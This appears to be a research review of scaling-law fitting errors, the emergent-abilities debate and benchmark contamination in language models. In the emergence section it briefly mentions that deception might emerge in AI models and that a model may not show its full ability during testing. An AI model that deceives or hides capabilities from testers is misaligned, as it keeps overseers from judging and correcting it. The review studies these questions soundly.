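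For a budget of 10²⁶ FLOPs, the Epoch AI team's 80% interval runs from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The low end means a model with 2 trillion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens, and the high end means 650 billion parameters and 26 trillion tokens.

### Whether the parameter counts matter

All of these fits rely on DeepMind's parameter counts, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that the counts don't match the Chinchilla paper's description of the models. They applied the standard formula for a transformer's parameter count to the listed widths, layers and attention heads. The results differed from all 50 published counts, by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. Counting five matrices in each attention layer instead of the standard four reproduced 44 of the 50.

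They then refitted the loss formula with each of the three sets of counts. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio was a little steadier with the standard counts, falling by about 0.6 for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 1.2 for the published counts, but the uncertainty is large enough that this difference may be noise.

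Tests with deliberately altered parameter counts showed that the type of error matters more than its size. If every count is too high by the same factor, the recommended ratio may shift, but it stays constant across compute budgets. Adding a fixed number c to every count multiplies the slope on log-log axes by N/(N + c). This distorts small models most, so the fit has to change α. If β stays near 0.37, the values of α from these tests imply that optimal model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.43 and 0.65. The recommended ratio would also rise with compute if c is positive and fall if c is negative.

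The analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues is a good defence of the 20-to-1 rule against the discrepancies they found in the table. They used the Epoch AI team's fitting code and DeepMind's runs, so it doesn't test the rule on new models.

### Bias in the parabola method

Czech and colleagues showed that the valley method gives slightly wrong answers even on noise-free data. They generated losses from the Chinchilla formula, applied the method, and compared the results with the known optimum. Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek have all used the method, which looks safer than fitting five constants at once because it needs only simple curve fits.

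The error arises because a parabola is symmetric, while the valley is steeper on one side unless α and β are equal. The lowest point of the fitted parabola therefore falls slightly to one side of the real minimum. The shift is the same at every budget, so the exponent is correct but every recommended size is wrong by the same factor. For the Chinchilla formula, the effect is small. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the recommended number of tokens is 0.3% too low if the tested sizes run from half to twice the best size, and 5.1% too low if they run from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size.

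Larger errors can arise when the tested model sizes aren't centred on the size with the lowest loss. This is common because researchers have to guess that size before they train anything. If the guess is off by the same factor at every budget, only the recommended sizes are wrong, but if the factor changes as budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too.

Czech and colleagues also recovered the runs that Meta used to plan Llama 3 405B. The parabola method gave an exponent of 0.537 for the growth of training data, the same as Meta published. At the model's full budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, it gave about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the loss formula. If the direct fit is right, training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million).

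Very little of that 60% comes from the parabola itself. In simulated Llama 3 data with sizes that drifted off-centre, the waste was only 0.2%. When the team removed off-centre points and budgets whose valleys hardly curved, the two methods nearly agreed on the real data. The main problem was therefore the choice of model sizes, to which the parabola method is especially sensitive. On DeepMind's runs, the same cleaning reduced the estimated waste only from 37.9% to 12.5%, so the methods still disagree there. All these percentages depend on the direct fit being correct, which no full-scale training run has confirmed.

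Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the formula directly but searching over only α and β, since ordinary linear regression finds the best E, A and B for any given values of those two. This makes the search much more reliable, but the information in the runs still limits the estimates.

### Why distant forecasts diverge

Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits gave compute forecasts that differed by factors of 14 to 146 across four datasets, including the DeepMind runs that the Epoch AI team had recovered. The standard method starts its search from about 3,000 combinations of constants and keeps the best result. On the four datasets, the error of that result was still 2% to 180% above the lowest possible.

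They could measure this shortfall because their method can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one. It rewrites the formula so that raising any constant raises every predicted loss. Within any block of possible constants, the highest and lowest predictions then come from two opposite corners. If even the most favourable predictions in a block would fit worse than the best fit found so far, the method discards the block. Otherwise it splits the block in two and repeats the test. It continues until it can prove that no remaining set of constants would improve the fit by more than a chosen margin.

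This guarantee doesn't cover the 14-fold and 146-fold figures. With five constants, finding the full range of forecasts at the precision needed was too slow, so those figures come from an ordinary search. The true range among fits of that quality may be wider than these figures show, but not narrower.

Such different fits can match the same runs because a change in one constant can offset a change in another. Over a limited range of compute, a low irreducible loss with a slow decline looks much like a higher irreducible loss with a faster decline, and the two curves separate only at larger scales. Small differences in loss also become large differences in compute. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the reducible loss falls as C^−0.178, so a 10% error in that loss means an error of about 70% in the compute needed to reach it.

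Imprecision in the fit matters more for some uses of the formula than for others. A laboratory dividing a compute budget slightly larger than its test runs can tolerate a fairly rough answer, because loss changes little near the best split between model size and training data. A forecaster estimating how much compute it would take to reach a much lower loss needs a more precise fit.

### Changing the formula

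The Chinchilla formula adds a term for model size to a term for data. This implies that a given amount of extra data lowers the loss equally for small and large models. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption on a published set of about 400 runs called Farseer and found that larger models benefit more. They proposed adding one constant, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

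With k = 1, the new formula is the same as Chinchilla's. On Farseer and on a new grid of 134 runs at Meta, the best values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45. For models or datasets somewhat larger than those in the fit, the new formula's average error was a third to a half of the old one's. For runs where both the model and the dataset were much larger, the error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on Meta's grid, which had only three such runs, but barely changed on Farseer, from 2.5% to 2.3%.

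Raising the sum to a power doesn't change where it is lowest, so the exponent for the best model size is still β/(α+β). But the new fit gives different values of α and β, which change the recommendations. On Farseer, the recommended number of tokens per parameter stays nearly constant as compute grows under the old formula but falls under the new one. Direct estimates from the slopes in the data also support a decline. The two recommendations differ about tenfold one order of magnitude beyond the data, and about a hundredfold at the scale of the largest current models. On Meta's own grid, though, the ratio rises under the new formula, so the decline isn't a general rule.

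The irreducible loss also changes, from 0.45 to 0.03 on Farseer. Videau and colleagues don't take this to mean that text is almost perfectly predictable, because their runs are too small to show whether the loss is approaching a floor or declining slowly, and either could account for the same flattening in the fit.

On DeepMind's original measurements, the new formula is about as accurate as the old one and k is much closer to 1, so there is little reason to replace the old formula for those runs. The choice matters more for models with an extreme ratio of size to data, where the Chinchilla formula made its largest errors on Farseer. Developers build such models. Llama 3 8B, for example, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

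### What other scaling papers leave out

The Epoch AI team could find DeepMind's mistakes because the figure stored the exact position and colour of each run and the source file happened to contain the unrounded constants. Few scaling papers provide much more, and many provide less. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 describe how they fitted their curves, 19 provide analysis code, and 17 provide either the scores or the trained models.

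Most of the papers that report their number of data points used fewer than 50. If those points scattered about as much as DeepMind's, 50 runs would give the exponent a standard error of about 0.04 and an 80% interval about 0.1 wide. An interval of that width around 0.5 covers nearly every text result in this dispute apart from OpenAI's, so a single small study can't do much to settle the exact value. A table of each run's model size, token count and final loss would let other researchers refit the formula and combine studies.

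## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Loss falls smoothly as language models grow, but scores on particular tasks sometimes stay flat across many model sizes and then rise steeply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples and defined an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...", so nobody could predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

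One of their examples is an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. The test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply above chance. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

Word in Context, a test of word meanings, is another example of how a flat curve can mislead experts. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the changes GPT-3's developers had proposed.

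Wei and colleagues warned that risks such as inadvertent deception might emerge in the same way. They didn't think the critical size was fixed, though. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where GPT-3 and a LaMDA model with 137 billion did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. The paper won an outstanding paper award at the NeurIPS conference, according to AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024).

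Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% | about 90% |
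| 0.7 | 3 | 3% | about 6% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% | almost none |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% | almost none |

The model in the first row already gets half its tokens right, but on a 100-question test it will usually score zero, the same as a model that can't do the task at all. The test would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of showing even one success.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo put this into a formula. If the loss per token falls with model size N as (N/c)^α, where α is negative, then the chance of getting one token right is exp(−(N/c)^α). For an answer of k tokens it is

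accuracy = exp(−k(N/c)^α).

The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. The team acknowledges that this is false, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

On a logarithmic axis of model size, raising k moves this curve to the right without changing its shape, so longer answers don't make the rise any steeper. If α = −0.5, going from one token to ten moves the curve to models 100 times as large. This shift brings the flat part of the curve into the range of sizes researchers have tested, and the rise may then fall between two neighbouring models. The team had access to only four GPT-3 sizes, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next one down.

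Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They noted that exact-match scoring could hide steady progress, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss on the correct answer fell even at model sizes where the score stayed flat. But they could not tell from this at what size the score would start to rise. They also thought a lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because they saw jumps on multiple-choice tasks too.

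But multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. The model gets full credit if the right option has the highest probability and no credit otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score on that question from 0 to 1.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo began with GPT-3 models and two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Under exact-match scoring, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must change, add or delete to get the right answer, and the improvement became gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance.

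This is the most direct of the three tests because only the scoring changed. But it covers only two tasks and one model family, and with four model sizes it is hard to tell a smooth curve from one with a bend.

The team next looked at jumps across all of BIG-Bench. In a list Wei had compiled by hand, only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any, and exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the jumps. This is weaker evidence if most tasks use those two metrics, since the most common metrics would have most of the jumps anyway. The team also pointed out that BIG-Bench has roughly 90,000 combinations of task, metric and model family, so some would probably show a jump by chance.

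LaMDA's outputs were available, so the team could rescore them. On multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump, the jumps disappeared when the team switched to the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better.

In the last test, the team deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported them. Small networks trained to reconstruct photographs improved gradually as they grew, but when the team counted the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the score jumped. Requiring several correct answers in a row produced a similar jump in networks that classify handwritten characters. These experiments show that a metric alone can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

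The paper therefore concludes only that some earlier claims of emergence appear to be mirages. It does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

Much of the later debate treats three separate questions as one: whether the curve is smooth, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether the threshold matters to people who use the model. An abrupt change can be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature, and a share price can be very hard to forecast even when it moves in small steps.

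### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared task scores with pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and did 28 smaller runs, all on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

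On eight of the twelve test sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, and the threshold remained. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but not because the models had become better at identifying the correct answers. Suppose a model puts 70% on one of four options at random and 10% on each of the others. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If it learns only to spread its probability evenly, the score improves to 0.75. In Du and colleagues' models, the Brier score got no better than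 0.75 before the threshold.

This may also explain some of LaMDA's smooth curves. A falling Brier score is evidence of growing ability only once it falls below the score for giving every answer equal probability.

Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, with scores climbing gradually once the loss has passed the threshold. Their continuous measures cover only two of the four test sets. The threshold of 2.2 also can't be applied to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens.

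In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, repeating the training with 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that could not, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew.

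With only one run at each size, improvement can therefore look smooth or sudden by luck. Suppose successful runs score 90 and failed ones score 5, and the chance of success at three sizes is 20%, 50% and 80%. The average scores rise steadily, from 22 to 47.5 to 73. But training one model at each size might give 5, 5 and 90, or 5, 90 and 90, or even 90, 5 and 90. Zhao and colleagues ran a counting task with 250 seeds and found that one seed gave a sharp jump and another a nearly straight line, with the same data and settings.

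The split remained when the team measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, which is a continuous quantity, so exact-match scoring alone doesn't explain it. There was also a true threshold in model size, since no one-layer model learned to handle longer numbers, however wide it was, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. But this threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher with one run per size could easily overestimate it.

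Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used a shortcut to test MMLU. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. They varied the share of practice questions and ran the training 80 times for each mixture. With 5% practice questions, most of the smaller models scored near zero. With 10%, they split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 scored around chance or better. The loss on the answers also split into groups, while the loss on the training text did not.

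This experiment is weaker evidence than the addition experiments. Guessing on MMLU scores 25%, so a model scoring near zero has failed to answer in the required format, and much of the split reflects format rather than knowledge. All 80 runs also started from the same pretrained model, so they vary less than 80 separate training runs would. At 10% practice questions, the larger model reached chance or better on every run, which the team attributes to its size. But it went through the data five times and the smaller model twice, so size may not be the whole reason.

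*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of the shared starting point by using Pythia, a public set of language models that includes ten full training runs at each of several sizes. The study tested whether each model could continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million. The ability appeared at different points in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models.

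The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two saved versions of the model, usually less than 1% of training apart. The test needs only one token, so the p¹⁰ effect can't explain this. Baherwani and colleagues traced it to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. When they copied attention patterns from the version just after the jump into the version just before it, the earlier version gained most of the improvement. The evidence is strong for these tasks, but the tasks are simple and the models are tiny by current standards.

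Both sides were partly right, because the scoring rule explains the GPT-3 arithmetic curves well but some other jumps remain under continuous scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, reaches the same conclusion and treats it as an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal workings.

### Predicting a score beforehand

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) that a smooth curve drawn after the fact doesn't show that anyone could have forecast it. The mirage paper doesn't explain how to tell which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, and in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

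Exact-match arithmetic scores are easier to forecast than multiple-choice scores. A forecaster who knows the length of the answers and has a good trend for the loss per token can calculate roughly where the arithmetic score will rise. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found that multiple-choice tests are harder. This later study, by a larger team that included all three mirage paper authors, examined five model families on twelve benchmarks.

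Their explanation is that the score depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. If the other three options have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If one of them has the remaining 0.6, it answers wrongly. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question, and these probabilities fluctuate a great deal as models grow. The fluctuations don't cancel out in the average, because a shift between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer.

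The team measured how much each step in calculating accuracy weakened the correlation with training compute on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions. They started with the log probability that the model gives the right answer out of everything it could write. This number had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of the questions. When they recalculated the probability relative to the listed options only, that share fell to about 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, but converting it to accuracy lowered the share further.

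This changes the practical advice in the 2023 paper, which recommended continuous metrics because they are probably better for forecasting. The Brier score is continuous and had made LaMDA's jumps disappear, but it doesn't restore the predictability lost when wrong options enter the calculation.

Even the trend between loss and task scores may not carry over from one setup to another. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

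The choice of validation data, the text on which researchers measure the loss, can even reverse a comparison. RedPajama and C4 are two collections of web text used to train models. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the loss was measured on C4. The order flipped when Lourie and colleagues used the loss on computer code instead, even though the CoQA scores were the same.

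Details of the test matter too. On CommonsenseQA, scores in Gadre and colleagues' data rose and fell as the loss improved, while a second group's scores followed a clear trend. The groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group's results showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

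These results are compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that loss predicts scores regardless of model size. Du and colleagues kept the training text, tokenizer and model design the same, while Lourie and colleagues show what can happen when these vary. The 39% figure from Lourie and colleagues describes one collection of tasks and shouldn't be read as a general rate. Gadre and colleagues had also reported that averages over dozens of benchmarks follow clearer trends than single tasks do. That helps a developer forecast general quality, but is less useful to someone worried about one dangerous skill.

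Other researchers are more optimistic. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) models task scores as a predictable function of a few observable quantities, and covers mathematics and programming as well as multiple choice. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two approaches to forecasting sudden jumps. PassUntil measures success rates finely enough to detect very rare successes in small models, whose scores would otherwise round to zero. Snell and colleagues train small models further on the task itself, which makes the ability appear at a smaller size, and use the shift to estimate the size at which it would appear without the extra training.

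A model's internals may also make it possible to predict a jump. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracks the ability to copy repeated text in public language models. Copying relies on an attention component that looks at the previous token. In the Pythia models, this component had reached about ten times its baseline strength after 1.07 billion training tokens, when copying was still almost absent. Copying had appeared by the next public checkpoint. In four of five sets of models, an alarm based on this component went off earlier than the best possible alarm based on loss.

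The ability to copy appears suddenly, but researchers can predict it because they already knew which component it depends on. For a skill such as planning a cyberattack, nobody has a comparable list of components to watch.

### Thresholds in use and the case for reassurance

According to Quanta Magazine, Jason Wei defended the original reports of emergence by arguing that, for abilities like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. An accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit, even if it is closer to the correct total than a smaller model's answer. Exact match is therefore the correct metric for the accountant, and the jump in usefulness is real.

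How sharp the threshold is in practice depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is useless to someone who gets a single try, but it may be quite useful to someone who can easily run thousands of attempts and recognise one that worked, such as a programmer with automatic tests.

Public coverage of the mirage result largely left out these distinctions. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (May 2023) presented the result as an answer to an open letter that had called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, partly because of unpredictable new capabilities. The article concluded that people needn't worry about creating artificial general intelligence by accident, and quoted Schaeffer as saying that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

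In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (2024), Andrew Ng applies the result to deception. He compares exact-match scoring to a ten-digit combination lock, which seems to open suddenly even if the odds of getting each digit right improve slowly. He concludes that abilities such as deception should also grow gradually, leaving plenty of time to spot problems as long as developers keep testing and monitoring.

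The combination lock example supports the opposite worry equally well. If a harmful task takes ten steps and every step has to work, the table above gives the success rates. Raising the success rate per step from 0.9 to 0.99 raises overall success from about one attempt in three to nine in ten. That change matters just as much to a victim even if each step improved gradually.

The mirage paper does support a way of getting earlier warning. When a model gets each step right half the time, testers who record only complete successes in 100 attempts will probably see none, whereas testers who score each step will see that it gets about half of them right. Scoring each step requires testers to know the steps in advance and have a score for each one. It also requires the model to show its full ability during the test, which is a particular problem with deception.

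Whether the warning comes early enough depends on how quickly developers move from one model to the next. An ability can improve smoothly with model size and still go from negligible to dangerous between two releases if the second model is much larger. GPT-3, for example, had a 26-fold gap between sizes.

Developers usually train a large model once. If Zhao and colleagues' findings on random seeds hold at that scale, a smaller model that lacks a skill may have been an unlucky run. Testers who treat its failure as the limit for models of that size could then miss a skill that the same training recipe sometimes produces.

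## Whether benchmark scores reflect memorised test questions

A test can also make a model look more capable than it is. Language models learn from text collected on the web, where many test questions also appear, often with their answers. Benchmark contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, are in the material a model learned from or can look up. The model may then get a question right by remembering the answer.

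Researchers check for memorisation by writing a new version of a test and comparing models' scores on the two versions. Some take a lower score on the new version as proof of memorisation. Others have found that the same models solve most of the new questions, which they couldn't do from memory alone. The comparison is also valid only if the new test is exactly as hard as the old one, which is difficult to arrange.

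### The rebuilt ImageNet test

For about a decade, researchers compared image-recognition models on the same photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They didn't train the models on these photographs, but they chose designs and settings partly by how well the models scored on them. Scores might therefore have risen on these photographs without improving as much on others, a problem called overfitting to the test set.

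For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model went from 83% to 72%. They doubted that overfitting caused the drop, because the models kept almost the same ranking and each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Newer models, which had the most opportunity to overfit, dropped slightly less than older ones. They concluded that the new images were a little harder.

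This was puzzling because the researchers had tried to match ImageNet's difficulty. They measured difficulty by selection frequency, the share of paid annotators who agree that an image matches its label. They collected candidate images from Flickr, asked about ten annotators to judge each one, and picked images so that the selection frequencies matched ImageNet's.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that this matching step had made the new test harder. Ten annotators give only a rough estimate of the share of all people who would select an image. ImageNet's images had already passed a quality filter and the Flickr candidates had not, so a high score from ten annotators is more likely to be luck for a Flickr image than for an ImageNet one.

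Suppose there are only two kinds of image, clear ones that 90% of annotators would select and unclear ones that 50% would select. Clear images make up 900 of 1,000 ImageNet images but 100 of 1,000 Flickr candidates. The researchers match images that exactly nine out of ten annotators selected.

| Source | Clear images selected by 9 of 10 | Unclear images selected by 9 of 10 | Average share a new set of annotators would select |
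|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 349 | 1 | 90% |
| Flickr | 39 | 9 | 83% |

Both groups scored 90% the first time, but the Flickr images drop to 83% when new annotators judge them. This is regression to the mean, in which items chosen for a high but noisy score tend to score closer to their original group's average when measured again.

Engstrom and colleagues also used a simple model in which the new test is a mixture of images like ImageNet's and images like the unfiltered candidates. With n annotators per image, the unfiltered share is k/(n + k), where k depends on how selection frequencies vary among the candidates. Adding annotators therefore reduces the bias but never removes it. If k is 4, the unfiltered share is 29% with 10 annotators and 9% with 40.

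The team then asked 40 new annotators to judge each image. The ImageNet images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. In the original measurement, the new images had been two points ahead. The new annotators had been screened and were paid more, so the two rounds aren't fully comparable, but the original annotations show the same bias. When the team repeated the selection with five of the original annotators per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap widened from 12 to 14 points.

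Reweighting the images by the new selection frequencies cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. A statistical model that allowed for the noise that remained even with 40 annotators cut it to 3.6 ± 1.5. So about 70% of the drop came from how Recht and colleagues had chosen the images. They were right that the new images were harder, and the re-analysis explained why their matching hadn't prevented this.

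The correction also weakened one of their arguments against overfitting. Each extra point on the old test now came with 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one, so newer models no longer had a clear advantage. The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting, real differences between the images, or further bias, for example because some annotators are more lenient than others.

### A new test modelled on GSM8K

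A language model's training text can include the test questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for signs of this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new word problems modelled on GSM8K. Their company, Scale AI, paid people to write the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that took as many. A second person solved each new problem, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. The team also discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's, because models do worse with larger numbers.

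The number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty, so the team ran further checks. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models whose training data predates GSM8K each did about equally well on both tests. This is weak evidence, because one of them, GPT-2, solves fewer than 1% of the problems in either test.

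These checks make a large difference in difficulty unlikely, but a test with 14 people can't rule out a difference of a few points. If anything, GSM1k may be slightly easier, because the second round of solving removed about a third of the original 2,108 problems, and confusing problems were probably the most likely to be removed. If GSM1k is easier, a drop in score on it would understate the effect of memorisation.

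Zhang and colleagues tested more than 60 models. In this table, a positive gap means the model did worse on the new problems. The alternative prompt uses a different answer format and worked examples that don't come from GSM8K.

| Model | Gap in points, standard prompt | Gap in points, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.4 | 1.3 |
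| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | −3.1 | 6.4 |

The most capable models of the time had little or no gap under the standard prompt, while the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern across families with both prompts, but the results for individual models are less reliable. DeepSeek-Math solved 19% of GSM8K with the standard prompt, probably because the scoring program didn't recognise its answer format, and 76% with the alternative one. Switching prompts changed its gap from −3.1 to 6.4.

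With tests of this size, a gap of three or four points can arise by chance. The largest gap among 60 models is also likely to be partly luck, because picking the largest favours models whose gaps were widened by chance. A claim that scores fell by "up to" some number therefore tends to exaggerate the effect on the worst model.

The largest reported drop also changed between versions of the paper. In May 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported drops of up to 13 points on 1,250 problems. The final version reports drops of up to 8 points on 1,205 problems. Between the two versions, the team noticed that the default limit of 256 tokens cut off some models before they finished their reasoning, and raised it to 1,000. An unfinished answer usually counts as wrong, so the old limit would have widened the gap for any model that wrote longer answers to the new problems. The change in the set of problems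 may also have contributed. Scale AI's web summary of the paper gives the older figure.

To test whether memorisation caused the gaps, the team measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions. A model usually assigns higher probability to text it was trained on. Models that assigned the questions higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps, although it did not assign the questions especially high probability. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

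Zhang and colleagues therefore think contamination is only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on similar problems or picked the version of a model that did best on GSM8K. Either would raise the score without the model seeing a test question.

Even the models with large gaps had learned a good deal that carried over to new problems. Phi-2 lost about six points but still solved half of the new problems, almost as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size. One would expect a fall of a few points from a model that can solve such problems and also gets some help from familiarity with the original questions.

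The leading models' small gaps could mean that their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or that the models were capable enough to answer the questions without having memorised them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

### New numbers in old questions

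Another approach is to alter the questions of an existing test. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Scores varied from one set of versions to the next and were usually lower than on the original questions. The team took this as evidence that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning.

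Desi Ivanova and co-authors later re-analysed these results and argued that chance alone would produce much of the variation. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving any question, whatever numbers the question contains. It will average 80 correct answers on sets of 100 questions, but its score will fall outside the range from 72 to 88 on about one set in 20. A spread of this size does not show that the model is sensitive to the numbers. Few benchmark developers check whether chance could explain differences in scores. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

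A consistent drop in scores across many models is less likely to be due to chance, but new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, in which case a lower score may reflect weaker arithmetic rather than memorisation. Zhang and colleagues had matched the sizes of the answers to avoid this problem.

Mirzadeh and co-authors found much larger drops, of up to 65%, when they added an irrelevant remark to each question. These drops are far too large to be noise, but an irrelevant remark could also cause errors in a model that had not been trained on the original question. The result is therefore better evidence that irrelevant text easily disrupted the models of 2024 than that those models had memorised the test.

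### Why overlap is not inflation

If the training text is public, researchers can search it for test questions. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text to do this. They cut each question into overlapping stretches of 50 characters and counted it as contaminated if at least 80% of the stretches appeared somewhere in the collection being searched. By this measure, 27.7% of a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions were in DCLM-baseline, a public collection of training text.

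The share depends heavily on the collection. For MMLU, it was between 9.0% and 13.5% in the three other collections the team reported. For SQuAD, a reading test, it was 2.7% in one web crawl from early 2025 and 33% in another.

None of these figures measures how much scores rose. Suppose a model trained on DCLM-baseline would have solved 70% of the overlapping MMLU questions anyway. Memorising all of them would then raise its total score by about 8 points (30% of the 27.7% that overlap). If it would have solved 90% anyway, it could gain at most about 3 points. The real gain is probably smaller, since a model may not remember a question that appears once or twice in trillions of tokens, and some copies lack the answer. In DCLM-baseline, this was true of about 11% of the contaminated questions across all the tests.

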